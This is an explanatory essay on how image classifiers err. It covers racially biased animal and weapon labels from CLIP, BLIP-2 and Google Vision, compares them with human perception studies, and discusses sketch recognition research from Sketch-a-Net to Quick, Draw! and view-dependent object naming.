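Every model gave harmful labels more often to the darkest-skinned group, but whether women or men received them more often varied by model. One of the smaller CLIP models gave them to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. For 245 people, or 4.4% of the total, every video led to harmful labels, so a single frame cannot explain those cases.

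#### Why the rates are so high

ImageNet's 1,000 labels are mostly names of objects and animals, and the researchers added only two for people, "face" and "people". A classifier that ranks those two first must still fill the other three places in its top five with other labels. Cropping a photo tightly to the face removes most of the objects it could name instead. The list also includes 18 apes and monkeys, which have faces too.

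Suppose CLIP gives a photograph shares of 70% for "face", 25% for "people" and 1% each for "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "macaque". The top two labels are right and together take 95%, but the rule still counts the face as an error. Meta's earlier procedure would not, because each animal label falls far below its threshold of 0.1 (10%). Conversely, the rule counts no error if "gorilla" comes first and the next four labels are harmless, though an app that displayed the top label would have insulted someone. Hazirbas and colleagues also counted faces whose top label was harmful, and found some, so the errors are not just a product of the rule.

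The networks in the other tests were also better prepared. The classifier in Meta's procedure was trained on labelled pictures of faces and people, whereas CLIP had only the words "face" and "people" to match, and few captions on the web describe a portrait in those words. "A smiling woman" might have been a much closer match, just as "child" was for pictures of toddlers.

The labels, the kind of crop and the rule were the same for every group, so they explain why the rates are high but not why the rates differ by skin tone. That difference must come from how the models represent the faces or from differences between the videos. The researchers did not equalise the lighting across groups, so some of the gap may be due to poorer exposure of dark skin.

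The size of the gap also depends on how we express it. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude from the ratios that BLIP-2's disparity is more than twice as bad as CLIP's, even though BLIP-2 does better on standard vision tasks. But the gap is practically the same for both models if we estimate it in standard deviations. This assumes that each face has a score for how strongly the model associates it with animals, that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that a face counts as an error above some cut-off. The error rates then imply that the average scores of the darkest and lightest groups are 1.40 standard deviations apart for CLIP and 1.36 for BLIP-2. On these assumptions, BLIP-2's ratio is higher because its overall error rate is lower.

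On the same assumptions, raising CLIP's cut-off by two standard deviations would reduce its rates to about 8% and 0.3%, but dark-skinned people would then be about 30 times as likely to be mislabelled. A stricter cut-off can therefore greatly reduce errors for everyone while nearly all the remaining errors affect one group.

#### Masks and confidence

Face masks sharply lowered the rate in every model, and eyewear, beards and moustaches also lowered it. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the nose and mouth when they choose animal labels. Another possible explanation is that ImageNet has labels for objects such as masks and sunglasses. If these labels take two or three of the top five places, fewer remain for monkey labels. Blurring the nose and mouth could distinguish these explanations, because it would hide those features without adding an object.

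The number of harmful labels did not rise or fall consistently with the size of the CLIP model, but the larger models were more confident in them. BLIP-2 was less confident than any of the CLIP models. This matters for removing errors with a confidence threshold, which catches only the labels that the model scores low.

#### What the rates mean for a product

An app built on CLIP would not label 73% of dark-skinned people as animals, because it would normally show only its best labels, work with whole photographs and have many more phrases for people. Its developers could also leave out "gorilla", as Google did. But the rates show what can happen when a developer writes a list of labels without people in mind. For example, if a hiker walks past a wildlife camera, its software might have only the names of 50 animals to choose from. The developer would have accidentally created much the same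 conditions as the test.

### How far the training data explains the bias

Radford and colleagues attribute CLIP's social biases to its training on unfiltered images and text from the internet. This is consistent with Meta's good results with unfiltered Instagram photographs, because Meta's networks learned from the images without their captions. But OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot count what it contains.

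Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find the people in the LAION-400M image collection and label about 200 million of them by perceived gender and race. The race labels are rough, and the software marked race as unclear for more than half of the people. On a sample of 648 images, the software's agreement with two human annotators had a kappa of 0.64, only slightly below the 0.65 between the annotators themselves.

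For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers then calculated how often images with the word in their captions showed women rather than men. They also measured whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed each word closer to pictures of women or of men. A linear fit between the two measures explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's gender bias across words, depending on the test pictures. If captions with "sailor" mostly accompany pictures of men, the model will usually link the word with men too.

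The remaining variation could come from indirect links. For example, a word that rarely appears with pictures of women may often appear with other words that are common alongside such pictures. Training may also exaggerate some associations. A correlation cannot prove that changing the counts would change the model, and Girrbach and colleagues note that testing this would require retraining CLIP from scratch.

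For race, the same analysis was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-white people. But Black people appeared with crime-related words in the captions 51% more often than their share of the collection would predict, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, while white people appeared with them 22% less often. This may help explain why the models Birhane and colleagues tested, which were trained on LAION data, so often chose "criminal" for Black faces.

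The main analysis did not count animal words, so it does not show whether any model learned to call Black people apes from captions that do so. Such a count also would not measure the effect of having too few photographs of Black people, which Google's former employees blamed for the 2015 error. White people outnumber Black people in LAION-400M by about four to one.

### Current chat models

No published study seems to have measured how often the chat models of 2025 and 2026 give people animal labels. The large tests of chat models have looked for other kinds of harm. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) collected over 57 million responses to 171,000 synthetic pictures of people at work. Each picture belonged to a set of nearly identical ones that differed in the person's apparent race, gender or build. Five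 open models answered questions such as which five keywords described the person, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a smaller sample.

Most responses were harmless. In the sets of pictures where toxicity varied most with race and gender, a picture of a Black person produced the most toxic response 40% to 50% of the time. GPT-4o's answers were less toxic, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. It refused 4% to 6% of the time when the picture showed an obese person, about five times as often as for the other people in that comparison.

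Howard and colleagues published the responses, so someone could search them for animal words. Most matches would need checking by hand, since a description of a zookeeper may well mention a gorilla. The result would apply only to models from 2024 or earlier. A new test would have to be large, because animal labels for people are probably rare. If a model gave an animal label to one person in 100,000, a test would need about 300,000 descriptions of people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

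*AnimalFarm* (2026) examines a related problem, hateful images that portray people as animal characters. It reports substantial safety gaps in both image generators and the systems meant to detect hateful images. The detectors may rely on recognising a human figure, and so miss a racist stereotype when the figure is a cartoon animal. But the paper tests whether AI systems recognise or produce deliberate insults, and a model could fail that test without mistaking a photograph of a person for an ape.

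### A thermometer labelled as a gun

In April 2020, Google's image-labelling service for businesses gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a hand-held thermometer. It labelled a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*. In a second test, the service again gave the label "gun" to a dark-skinned hand with a thermometer, but the label changed to "monocular" when the testers covered the hand with a salmon-coloured overlay.

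The overlay is a better test than comparing two photographs, because the thermometer, the pose and the background stay the same. It shows that the appearance of the hand affected the label. But a flat layer of colour also changes contrast and hides shadows, so skin tone may not be the only cause. The label "monocular" was also wrong, so the service evidently did not recognise the thermometer in either version.

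Google apologised, and within days the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. The company said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, had found no evidence of systematic bias, and had adjusted its confidence scores. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several more images and thought the label might be inaccurate without reflecting a statistical bias. A few pictures are not enough to measure an error rate, so to settle the question someone would have had to photograph hundreds of hands of different skin tones, each holding the same thermometer, and count how often the service returned "gun" for each skin tone.

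AlgorithmWatch suggests that Google's training images included very few hand-held thermometers and probably showed dark-skinned people more often in violent scenes. Google has not published the data, so this is a guess, though the crime-related captions in LAION-400M make it more plausible. If the guess is right, the network used dark skin as a shortcut when the object was rare in its training images.

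### People who mistake tools for guns

People can make a very similar mistake. In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne showed people a Black or white face and then a picture of a handgun or a hand tool, each for a fifth of a second. They pressed a key to say which object they had seen. They were more likely to call a tool a gun after a Black face than after a white one.

Payne (2002) notes that this difference appeared mainly when people had to respond quickly. According to the teaching site InThinking, people answered wrongly on 29% of all trials when they had half a second to respond, compared with 6% in a pilot study without time pressure. The face had no clear effect in the pilot.

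Payne and two colleagues later asked whether the faces changed what people saw or only how they answered. In Ohio State News' *Whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns*, Payne said people "knew the correct response" but bias sometimes swayed their snap judgments. With enough time, they could almost always tell a gun from a tool. The stereotype seems to have made "gun" the easier answer, and people needed a moment to reject it. Other psychologists have since found that the bias shrinks when people pay attention to something other than race, even the colour of a dot on the face.

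Google's service had apparently not learned to recognise a thermometer, whereas Payne's participants had to choose between two familiar objects. If "thermometer" was missing from its label set, the service could not have given the right answer, and if the label was there, the network had probably been trained on too few examples to use it. More time would not have helped, because the service would normally perform the same calculation each time it received the picture.

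The remedies differ for the same reason. A person needs more time or a reason to attend to the object, while the classifier needs training pictures of thermometers in hands of every skin colour. Raising the confidence threshold for "gun" can hide the mistake, as Google's adjustment apparently did, but it does not make the network better at recognising thermometers.

The errors may still share a distant cause. People learn to associate Black people with weapons partly from news and films, and a network can learn the same association from images and captions on the web. If a person and a classifier both mistook the same tool for a gun, error consistency would count that as agreement. But if both saw the picture again without a deadline, the person would nearly always correct the answer, while the classifier would repeat it.

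## A sketch recogniser that outscored people, and photo classifiers that could not read drawings

Line drawings have almost none of the colour, shading and background that a classifier can use in a photograph, yet people can recognise a cup from a few strokes. In 2015, the year of the Google Photos error, a program identified hand-drawn sketches correctly more often than people did. Classifiers trained on photographs, however, failed on outlines that people found easy. Most of the difference between the programs came from their training data.

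### The TU-Berlin drawings

The recogniser outscored people on a collection of sketches from the Technical University of Berlin. For *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?*, Eitz, Hays and Alexa (2012) gave people the name of an everyday object, such as "teapot" or "car", and asked for a drawing that others would recognise. The 1,350 participants were not artists and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They produced 20,000 drawings, 80 in each of 250 categories, and spent a little over two minutes on each. The files also record the order in which participants drew the lines.

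Eitz and colleagues had people assign each drawing to one of the 250 categories. People chose the right one 73% of the time, while guessing would have given 0.4%. The program the researchers built for comparison reached 56%.

The right answer was the word the researchers had given the person drawing, so the 73% depends on the drawings as well as on the people looking at them. *Freehand Sketch Recognition Using Deep Features* (Sarvadevabhatla and Babu, 2015) reproduces a sketch of two concentric shapes that could be a tyre or a donut. Someone who answers "donut" when the person drawing meant a tyre has not misread the picture. Because of such cases, other researchers picked out 160 categories with less ambiguous drawings, and Sarvadevabhatla and Babu used only those.

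### How Sketch-a-Net worked

In *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2015) started from a convolutional network, the standard image classifier at the time. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a high value wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as a slanting edge. Later layers apply more filters to these values, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

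Designers of photo classifiers had been making the first filters smaller, in some cases only 3 pixels by 3, but Yu and colleagues made theirs 15 by 15. A small round patch of a photograph may have enough texture to distinguish an eye from a button, but in a drawing both are circles, so the network needs more of the surrounding lines to tell them apart.

The program then made use of stroke order, in three steps:

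1. It divided the strokes of a drawing into an early, a middle and a late group.
2. It made six images from them: each group alone, the early and middle groups together, the middle and late groups together, and the whole drawing.
3. It fed the six images into the network as a stack, much as a photo classifier takes in the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph.

People usually draw the main outline first and the details afterwards, but the order varies between kinds of object, so it can help distinguish objects with similar parts.

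The amount of detail also varies, since one person draws a stick figure where another draws a portrait. The researchers trained five copies of the network, each on drawings with a different amount of blur. They blurred drawings by shrinking them, to as little as 64 pixels across, and enlarging them again, which removed fine detail but kept the general layout.

To name a new drawing, the program took 512 numbers from a late layer of each of the five networks, 2,560 in all. It compared them with the corresponding numbers for the training drawings and chose a category from the five closest matches. It did this for ten cropped or mirrored versions of the drawing and took a majority vote.

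Yu and colleagues trained the program on two-thirds of the collection, about 53 drawings per category, and tested it on the remaining third. They added shifted, tilted and mirrored copies to the training drawings. For comparison, they tested AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier from 2012.

| Program or observer | Accuracy on TU-Berlin |
|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on photographs, with a new final stage trained on drawings | 67.1% |
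| AlexNet trained on drawings only | 68.6% |
| Sketch-a-Net, one network, no stroke order | 72.2% |
| Sketch-a-Net, one network, with stroke order | 72.6% |
| People | 73.1% |
| Sketch-a-Net, five networks, with stroke order | 74.9% |

In the table, the larger filters and other changes to the basic design brought the program within a percentage point of people's accuracy. Stroke order then added 0.4 points to a single network, and the five levels of blur added another 2.3. These figures don't support Queen Mary University of London's *New computer program first to recognise sketches more accurately than a human*, which credits the program's success particularly to stroke order.

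### What "beats humans" meant

The program's lead of 1.8 points amounts to about 360 of the 20,000 drawings, a gap that chance is unlikely to produce. But the program had been trained on about 13,000 labelled drawings from the same collection, made by the same group of people under the same instructions. The people it was compared with had only their general knowledge of what things look like and how others draw them.

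The bird drawings show how much this preparation could help. The collection has separate categories for "seagull", "pigeon", "flying bird" and "standing bird". Sketch-a-Net averaged 42.5% on these four, and people 24.8%. But the categories overlap, since a pigeon in the air is also a flying bird. Someone who recognised every drawing as a bird and then picked one of the four at random would score 25%, about the same as people did. People labelled only two of the 80 seagull drawings correctly (2.5%), and most of their wrong answers were another kind of bird. The program got 23.9% of the seagulls right.

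The program could learn from its training drawings what people tend to draw when asked for a "seagull" rather than a "flying bird", perhaps longer wings or a different pose. People could probably learn this too from 50 labelled examples of each. A person without that practice who calls a seagull a flying bird has still understood the drawing. The four bird categories account for about 57 drawings of the program's lead over people, roughly a sixth of the total.

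Yu and colleagues describe the program's mistakes as very reasonable, giving examples such as confusing a guitar with a violin and a windmill with a fan. A person might well make those mistakes too. But these are a few chosen examples, and the researchers did not calculate how often people and the program failed on the same drawings.

A fairer comparison would have let people practise on the training drawings, or tested the program on drawings from another source. Participants presumably drew most objects from the usual angle, so the score is also a poor guide to how well the program would recognise objects drawn from unusual angles. The result does show that a network trained on enough drawings could match unpractised people on more drawings of the same kind.

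### Photo classifiers and outlines

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with four convolutional networks trained only on photographs, from the ImageNet collection. The test pictures showed objects from 16 categories, such as cats, chairs and bicycles. People and networks both recognised almost all the colour photographs, and did equally well when the researchers removed the colour. When the researchers filled in each object with solid black, the networks became much less accurate than people. The gap was wider still for versions reduced to lines along the edges.

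The photo classifiers may have failed on line drawings because these were unlike the images they were trained on, and a network may do badly on any unfamiliar kind of image. Alternatively, they may have relied on surfaces such as fur, feathers or metal, which a line drawing leaves out. Researchers use the term texture bias for this tendency to classify by surface pattern rather than overall shape.

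### A cat with the skin of an elephant

To test for texture bias without using drawings, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another. They began with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. All four networks had labelled every one of these correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to produce 1,280 combinations.

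The best-known example is a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network called ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat", with a score of 71%. It labelled the combined picture "Indian elephant", with a score of 64%, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of visual noise that limited further processing by the brain. They then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them to choose the object they saw, and that there was no right or wrong answer.

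| Observer | Answers that matched the shape | Answers that matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Some of the combined pictures were hard for both people and networks. ResNet-50 therefore chose the shape in 22.1% of the answers that matched one of the two cues, but in a smaller share of all its answers.

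One reason for the bias towards texture may be that ImageNet rarely requires a network to use an object's whole shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show how an object's parts fit together. Its top five labels still included the correct one for 70% of ImageNet photographs. If small patches are enough for that accuracy, a network can rely on texture, and training does little to make it learn outlines.

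The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A cat might now have the brushwork of a seascape, so its texture no longer indicated what it was. On these pictures, the network limited to small patches had the right label among its top five guesses only 10% of the time. When a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures gave an answer matching either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% after ordinary training. Since its design had not changed, the original preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

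The network trained on repainted pictures could also classify ordinary photographs. Without having trained on any, it had the right label among its top five for 82.6% of them. The network trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted pictures.

### Retraining the later layers

A network that labels a cat "elephant" may still encode the cat's shape in an earlier layer. Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) looked for such information in *The Representation of Object Drawings and Sketches in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by giving a photo-trained network photographs, drawings and rougher sketches of the same objects. As expected, it classified the drawings and sketches poorly.

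The researchers then examined whether the same objects produced similar patterns of values in photographs and drawings at each layer, such as whether a cat was closer to a dog than to a car in both. The similarities between objects were much the same for photographs and drawings in the intermediate layers, but this correspondence disappeared in the later layers, which turn the features into labels. Singer and colleagues found that texture bias contributed both to this loss and to the poor accuracy.

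They then retrained only the later layers on a collection of drawings, and the network learned to recognise drawings. The earlier layers, trained only on photographs, had evidently learned enough for this, so the original failure came from how the later layers used that information.

This helps to explain why AlexNet with a new final stage did fairly well on the TU-Berlin drawings. Sarvadevabhatla and Babu had used much the same method. They fed the output of a late layer of a photo-trained network into a simple classifier, which they trained on drawings. On the 160 clearer categories, their method did 3% to 11% better than the previous best. They also thickened the pen lines, because fine details tend to vanish in a network's deeper layers.

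People don't need this retraining. Someone who knows what an elephant looks like can usually recognise a line drawing of one, and children begin to understand drawings early.

### Was it texture after all?

The test with the mismatched pictures, known as the cue-conflict experiment, became the standard way to measure texture bias. But it may have exaggerated the effect, as *Signal Strength and Noise* argued in 2022.

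*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) notes that the pictures contain far more texture than shape. The elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, while the cat's shape is mostly a thin outline. When the experimenters made the background white and then gradually restored its texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture gradually rose. Enlarging the object had a similar effect. If a cat doubles in height and width, its outline doubles in length but its area quadruples.

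In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) repeat the objection about the background and add two more. First, the repainted surfaces kept some colour and pieces of contour from the texture picture, so an answer that matched the texture may have depended on more than texture. Second, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons may have influenced people when they were unsure, but seem unlikely to account for most of their 95.9% preference for shape.

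Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, instead of putting different kinds in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of 3 by 3 squares and shuffled them. A grid of 6 by 6 also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges. Twenty people took part and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each observer achieved on the original photographs.

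| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost the most accuracy when the shuffling broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. But smoothing the surfaces reduced this network's accuracy by about 20% and people's by about 2%, so the network seems to have depended on texture much more than people did. The comparison is imperfect because the smoothing left about half of the texture, by the researchers' measure, and removed some of the shape.

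The two experiments also differ in that one measures which cue prevails when two conflict, while the other measures how well an observer copes when a cue is weak. A network could therefore prefer texture when cues conflict and still depend more on local shape in ordinary photographs.

Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle, and CLIP came very close to people in every column. Some of this improvement may come from training on damaged pictures, since modern training often hides parts of an image. Not every later network improved. MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, kept only 21.7% of its accuracy after the same shuffle.

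If older networks relied on local shape, their failure on line drawings needs another explanation, because a drawn ear is still shaped like an ear. Part of the reason may be that a pen line is a thin dark stripe on white paper, while an edge in a photograph is a border between two surfaces. Training on photographs would do little to teach a network to treat the two alike. The retraining by Singer and colleagues fits this account, since a collection of drawings was enough to correct the later layers. The best-supported explanation is therefore that the networks were trained on too few drawings, and that relying on texture made the problem worse.

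### Sketches drawn in four to 32 seconds

By 2023 many more kinds of network were available, and researchers could test whether the drawings that were difficult for people were also difficult for networks. For *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object. The 5,563 people who drew them worked from photographs, with a limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per sketch. When they had less time, they drew fewer strokes and their sketches were more ambiguous.

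Another group of 1,709 participants, some of whom had also drawn, named a sample of 8,192 sketches. For each sketch, they could type up to five guesses, chosen from 1,854 possible labels. The right label made up 3.1% of their answers for the 4-second sketches and 19.9% for the 32-second ones.

These figures are far below the 73% on the TU-Berlin drawings, but the tasks were different. The TU-Berlin participants had spent about two minutes on each drawing, and there were only 250 categories to choose from. In SEVA, every extra guess also counted as an answer, so someone who typed "lion", "dog" and "bear" for a drawing of a lion was counted as right only a third of the time.

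The 17 networks in the comparison had an easier task than people, because Mukherjee and colleagues trained a final stage for each network on the sketches, and that stage could choose only among the 128 labels that were correct for at least one sketch. The researchers therefore compared patterns of accuracy rather than raw accuracy. For example, they checked whether a network was also less accurate on the types of sketch that people found hard, such as lions drawn in 4 seconds.

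They compared in the same way how widely the answers were spread, and how closely the wrong answers were related in meaning to the right one. On all three measures the networks resembled people to some extent, but even the best matched people much less closely than people matched each other. CLIP was among the most accurate networks and the most similar to people.

The third measure comes closest to measuring whether a mistake is reasonable. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score near 0.5 means that related labels were no more common than unrelated ones. People scored 0.63 on the 4-second sketches and 0.79 on the 32-second ones. Even when they could not name a rough sketch, their guesses tended to be related to the correct label.

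### Vision-language models and sketches

Models like CLIP can classify drawings without retraining. In *SEA*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that such a model gave the right category an average probability of 0.62 for the TU-Berlin drawings and 0.29 for drawings from the game Quick, Draw!, many of which are unfinished because the game stops the player once its program guesses the object.

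The 0.62 is the average share the model gave to the right category, so it is not comparable with the human accuracy of 73%. A model that gave the right category a share of 0.62 every time would always be right, because no other category could have a larger share. The actual shares varied widely. The most common value was about 0.96, but enough drawings had very low shares to bring the average down.

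The average was 0.86 on Park and colleagues' new collection of 23,100 drawings. But the researchers had used GPT-4o to caption each drawing and discarded any whose caption did not name the object, which would tend to remove drawings that other models also find difficult.

The same researchers tested whether models could tell which parts a drawing included, such as a zebra's stripes or nostrils. GPT-4o's answers matched those of human annotators 85.5% of the time, and those of Molmo, the best open model, matched 81.2% of the time. The reported figures imply that about 64% of the parts were present, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 64%. SmolVLM, a very small model, scored 52.6%.

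Models can find it harder to use a sketch than to recognise it. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) gave models a photograph and a sketch of an object, and asked them to find or count the matching objects in the photograph. Open models struggled, even when they could partly interpret the sketch. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of training data that combines sketches, photographs and text. They trained their own model on 600,000 such examples and then on the tasks themselves, and it outperformed the other open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This supports their explanation, though practice at the tasks probably accounts for some of the improvement.

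A model can also answer correctly about a drawing by knowing how people draw, with little use of the picture. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order the person had drawn the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5 nano 0.81 and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B 0.46 on a measure of how often pairs of parts were in the right order, where 1 is complete agreement. The models did best on objects such as suitcases and coffee cups, which nearly everyone draws in the same order.

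The researchers then blanked out the sketch, withheld it or replaced it with one that did not match, and concluded that the models' sense of drawing order comes from their language component. Sketch-a-Net received the actual order of the strokes, whereas these models apparently relied on the order in which people usually draw. In a separate pilot study, a model located an object's parts less accurately as the researchers moved from photographs to sparser and sparser sketches.

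No one seems to have published how accurately the strongest models of 2026 name the TU-Berlin drawings. The drawings and their labels have been online for years, so they may well be in the models' training data. A fair comparison would need to use new drawings and have people and models choose from the same list of categories.

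## Quick, Draw! and the pig drawn from the side

In one example, a sketch recogniser missed an object because of the angle in Quick, Draw!, a game that Google put online in November 2016. Players' drawings also train the game's network, so how players usually draw an object determines which views are common in the training data.

### How a pig became a dog

The player gets a word, such as "bicycle", and has 20 seconds to draw it. A neural network guesses while the player draws, and the player wins if it guesses the word in time. On the game's page, Google asks players to help teach the network by adding their drawings to a public collection. After the game, players can see which drawings the network found most similar to their own.

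The collection quickly grew to 800 million drawings from 20 million people, according to Jana and Lovejoy (2017) in *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset*. Google had released 50 million of the drawings. The public files cover 345 categories. *Quick, Stat!* (Fernandez-Fernandez, Victores and colleagues, 2019) examined three of them, each with between 116,000 and 129,000 drawings.

The network made some odd mistakes from the start. Begley (2016), in *Google’s AI Game Can Guess What You Are Drawing*, was impressed by it but noted that some of its misses "would be obvious to the human eye".

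A writer for Vice playing Quick, Draw! drew a pig from the side, "a classic landscape pig drawing", and the game kept labelling it a dog. The end screen showed what the writer called "pig portraits", presumably faces seen from the front. The writer concluded that most players had drawn pigs that way, which seemed to explain the error.

That conclusion may well be right, but an end screen shows only a few drawings, and the game does not pick them at random. Nobody seems to have published a count of how players draw pigs.

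### Why "dog" can be the best guess

If most players do draw pigs from the front, the network's answer may have been sensible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that players have drawn 100 pigs and 100 dogs, and that 10 of the pigs and 60 of the dogs are side views. Only 10 of the 70 side views are pigs, so a new side view with no other clue to the animal has about a 14% chance of being a pig.

A classifier that answers "dog" to every side view will be right 60 times out of 70, while one that always answers "pig" will be right 10 times. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is also lowest when the classifier assigns a probability of 0.86 to "dog" and 0.14 to "pig". More training on the same mix of drawings would bring the network closer to those probabilities, so it would more consistently label pigs drawn from the side as dogs.

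The calculation holds only if there are no other clues, but a drawing of a pig usually has some. Suppose that half of the side-view pigs have a curly tail, but only one in 50 of the side-view dogs. The 70 side views would then include 5 pigs and 1.2 dogs with curly tails, so a side view with a curly tail would have an 81% chance of being a pig. A network that could use the tail should answer "pig" despite the shortage of side-view pigs.

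The mix of views therefore explains the mistake only if the tail and snout were unclear in the drawing or the network had not learned to use them. The second explanation is plausible because the game was new. The Vice writer guessed that thousands of people had drawn a house by then. If the same was true of pigs and 10% were side views, the network had seen a few hundred side views, in many styles. With more than 100,000 pigs, it would have seen over 10,000, which should be enough to learn what a tail looks like.

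Timing also matters because the network guesses from unfinished drawings. A body with four legs and a blank head could be almost any farm animal. A person watching might also guess "dog", but would change the answer once the snout appeared.

### The snout and the tail

People can use these details even if they have never seen a drawing of a pig from the side. They know a pig is a solid animal with a flat snout at one end and a curly tail at the other, and can work out roughly how these would look from another angle. For the network, a snout is two dots in a circle from the front and a blunt bump on an outline from the side. It has to learn from examples that both belong to a pig.

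*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) gives some support to the idea that people rely on a few telling details. In an online game, 102 people marked the parts of a Quick, Draw! sketch that they thought most important for recognising it. The researchers compared these marks with the parts that mattered most to a generative model, a program that makes new drawings of an object after seeing one example. For a cat's head, people picked out the ears, while the model gave weight to the whole outline.

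The evidence is indirect because the model's task was to draw objects, not name them. People also earned points when a classifier recognised the parts they had marked, so they may have chosen parts they expected a computer to recognise. But if a recogniser also spread its attention over the whole outline, a pig's long body and four legs would count heavily towards "dog", and its small tail would count for little.

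The largest study of the game's drawings shows that a network can represent two pictures of the same thing very differently. For *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) obtained 2.6 billion drawings from 2016 to 2019 and grouped a large sample by visual similarity using DINOv2, Meta's network trained without labels. Pizzas fell into two groups, slices and whole pizzas. In a ranking of 344 categories by similarity to the slices, triangles came first and whole pizzas came 284th.

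Across all the categories with several groups of drawings, the group most similar to a given group came from the same category only 6.3% of the time. Learning to recognise whole pizzas therefore does little to help a classifier recognise a slice, and the same is probably true of a pig's face and a pig's body. People connect the slice with the whole because they have cut up pizzas.

Readers of the Vice article can easily overrate people here, though, because they know the drawing is meant to be a pig before they look at it. Liter and Bülthoff (1997), in *View canonicality affects naming but not name verification of common objects*, found that the angle affected how well people named an object but not how well they checked a name they had been given. Nobody seems to have shown the writer's pig to people who didn't know the answer. People often failed to name the quick sketches that Mukherjee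 and colleagues collected, so some might have said "dog" too. Pigs and dogs have a similar build, so this would be the kind of mistake that Rosenberg considered reasonable.

### Which views people find hard

People also recognise objects better from some angles than others. A canonical view is the angle from which people usually picture, photograph or draw an object and recognise it fastest. The psychologists Palmer, Rosch and Chase introduced the term in 1981. Blanz, Tarr and colleagues (1996), in *What object attributes determine canonical views?*, describe their four experiments, which used 15 familiar objects:

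1. People ranked 12 photographs of each object, taken from different angles.
2. People heard an object's name, formed a mental image of it and described which surfaces they could see.
3. People photographed each object from the angle they preferred.
4. People named the objects in photographs taken from the best angle, the worst and two in between.

People favoured much the same views in all of the first three tasks, usually three-quarter views, which show several sides of an object at once. In the fourth task, they named objects faster the closer the photograph was to the preferred view.

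Blanz and colleagues let people turn computer models of objects freely on a screen and choose the best view of each for a brochure. Most chose an oblique view of the cow, from the left or right and slightly above the ground. If the same is true of pigs, neither the writer's side view nor the other players' portraits showed the pig from its canonical view.

Players probably avoid the three-quarter view because it takes much more skill to draw in 20 seconds than a flat face or side. The most common view in a collection of quick drawings can therefore differ from the view people recognise best, and a network trained on the collection will learn the common one.

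#### Objects seen end-on

Lawson and Humphreys (1999), in *The Effects of View in Depth on the Identification of Line Drawings*, measured how much an awkward angle harms recognition. They used 36 familiar objects with a long horizontal axis, such as a can-opener, and turned each in steps of 30 degrees. At 0 degrees the viewer saw the object from the side, and at 90 degrees it pointed straight at the viewer. In an earlier experiment, people had named line drawings of the objects as fast as they could. In the new experiment, 84 people named silhouettes without time pressure.

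| Angle | Errors on line drawings | Time to name line drawings | Errors on silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (side-on) | 12.3% | 1,006 ms | 27.4% |
| 30° | 10.7% | 974 ms | 21.4% |
| 60° | 9.5% | 939 ms | 20.2% |
| 90° (end-on) | 15.1% | 1,032 ms | 56.0% |
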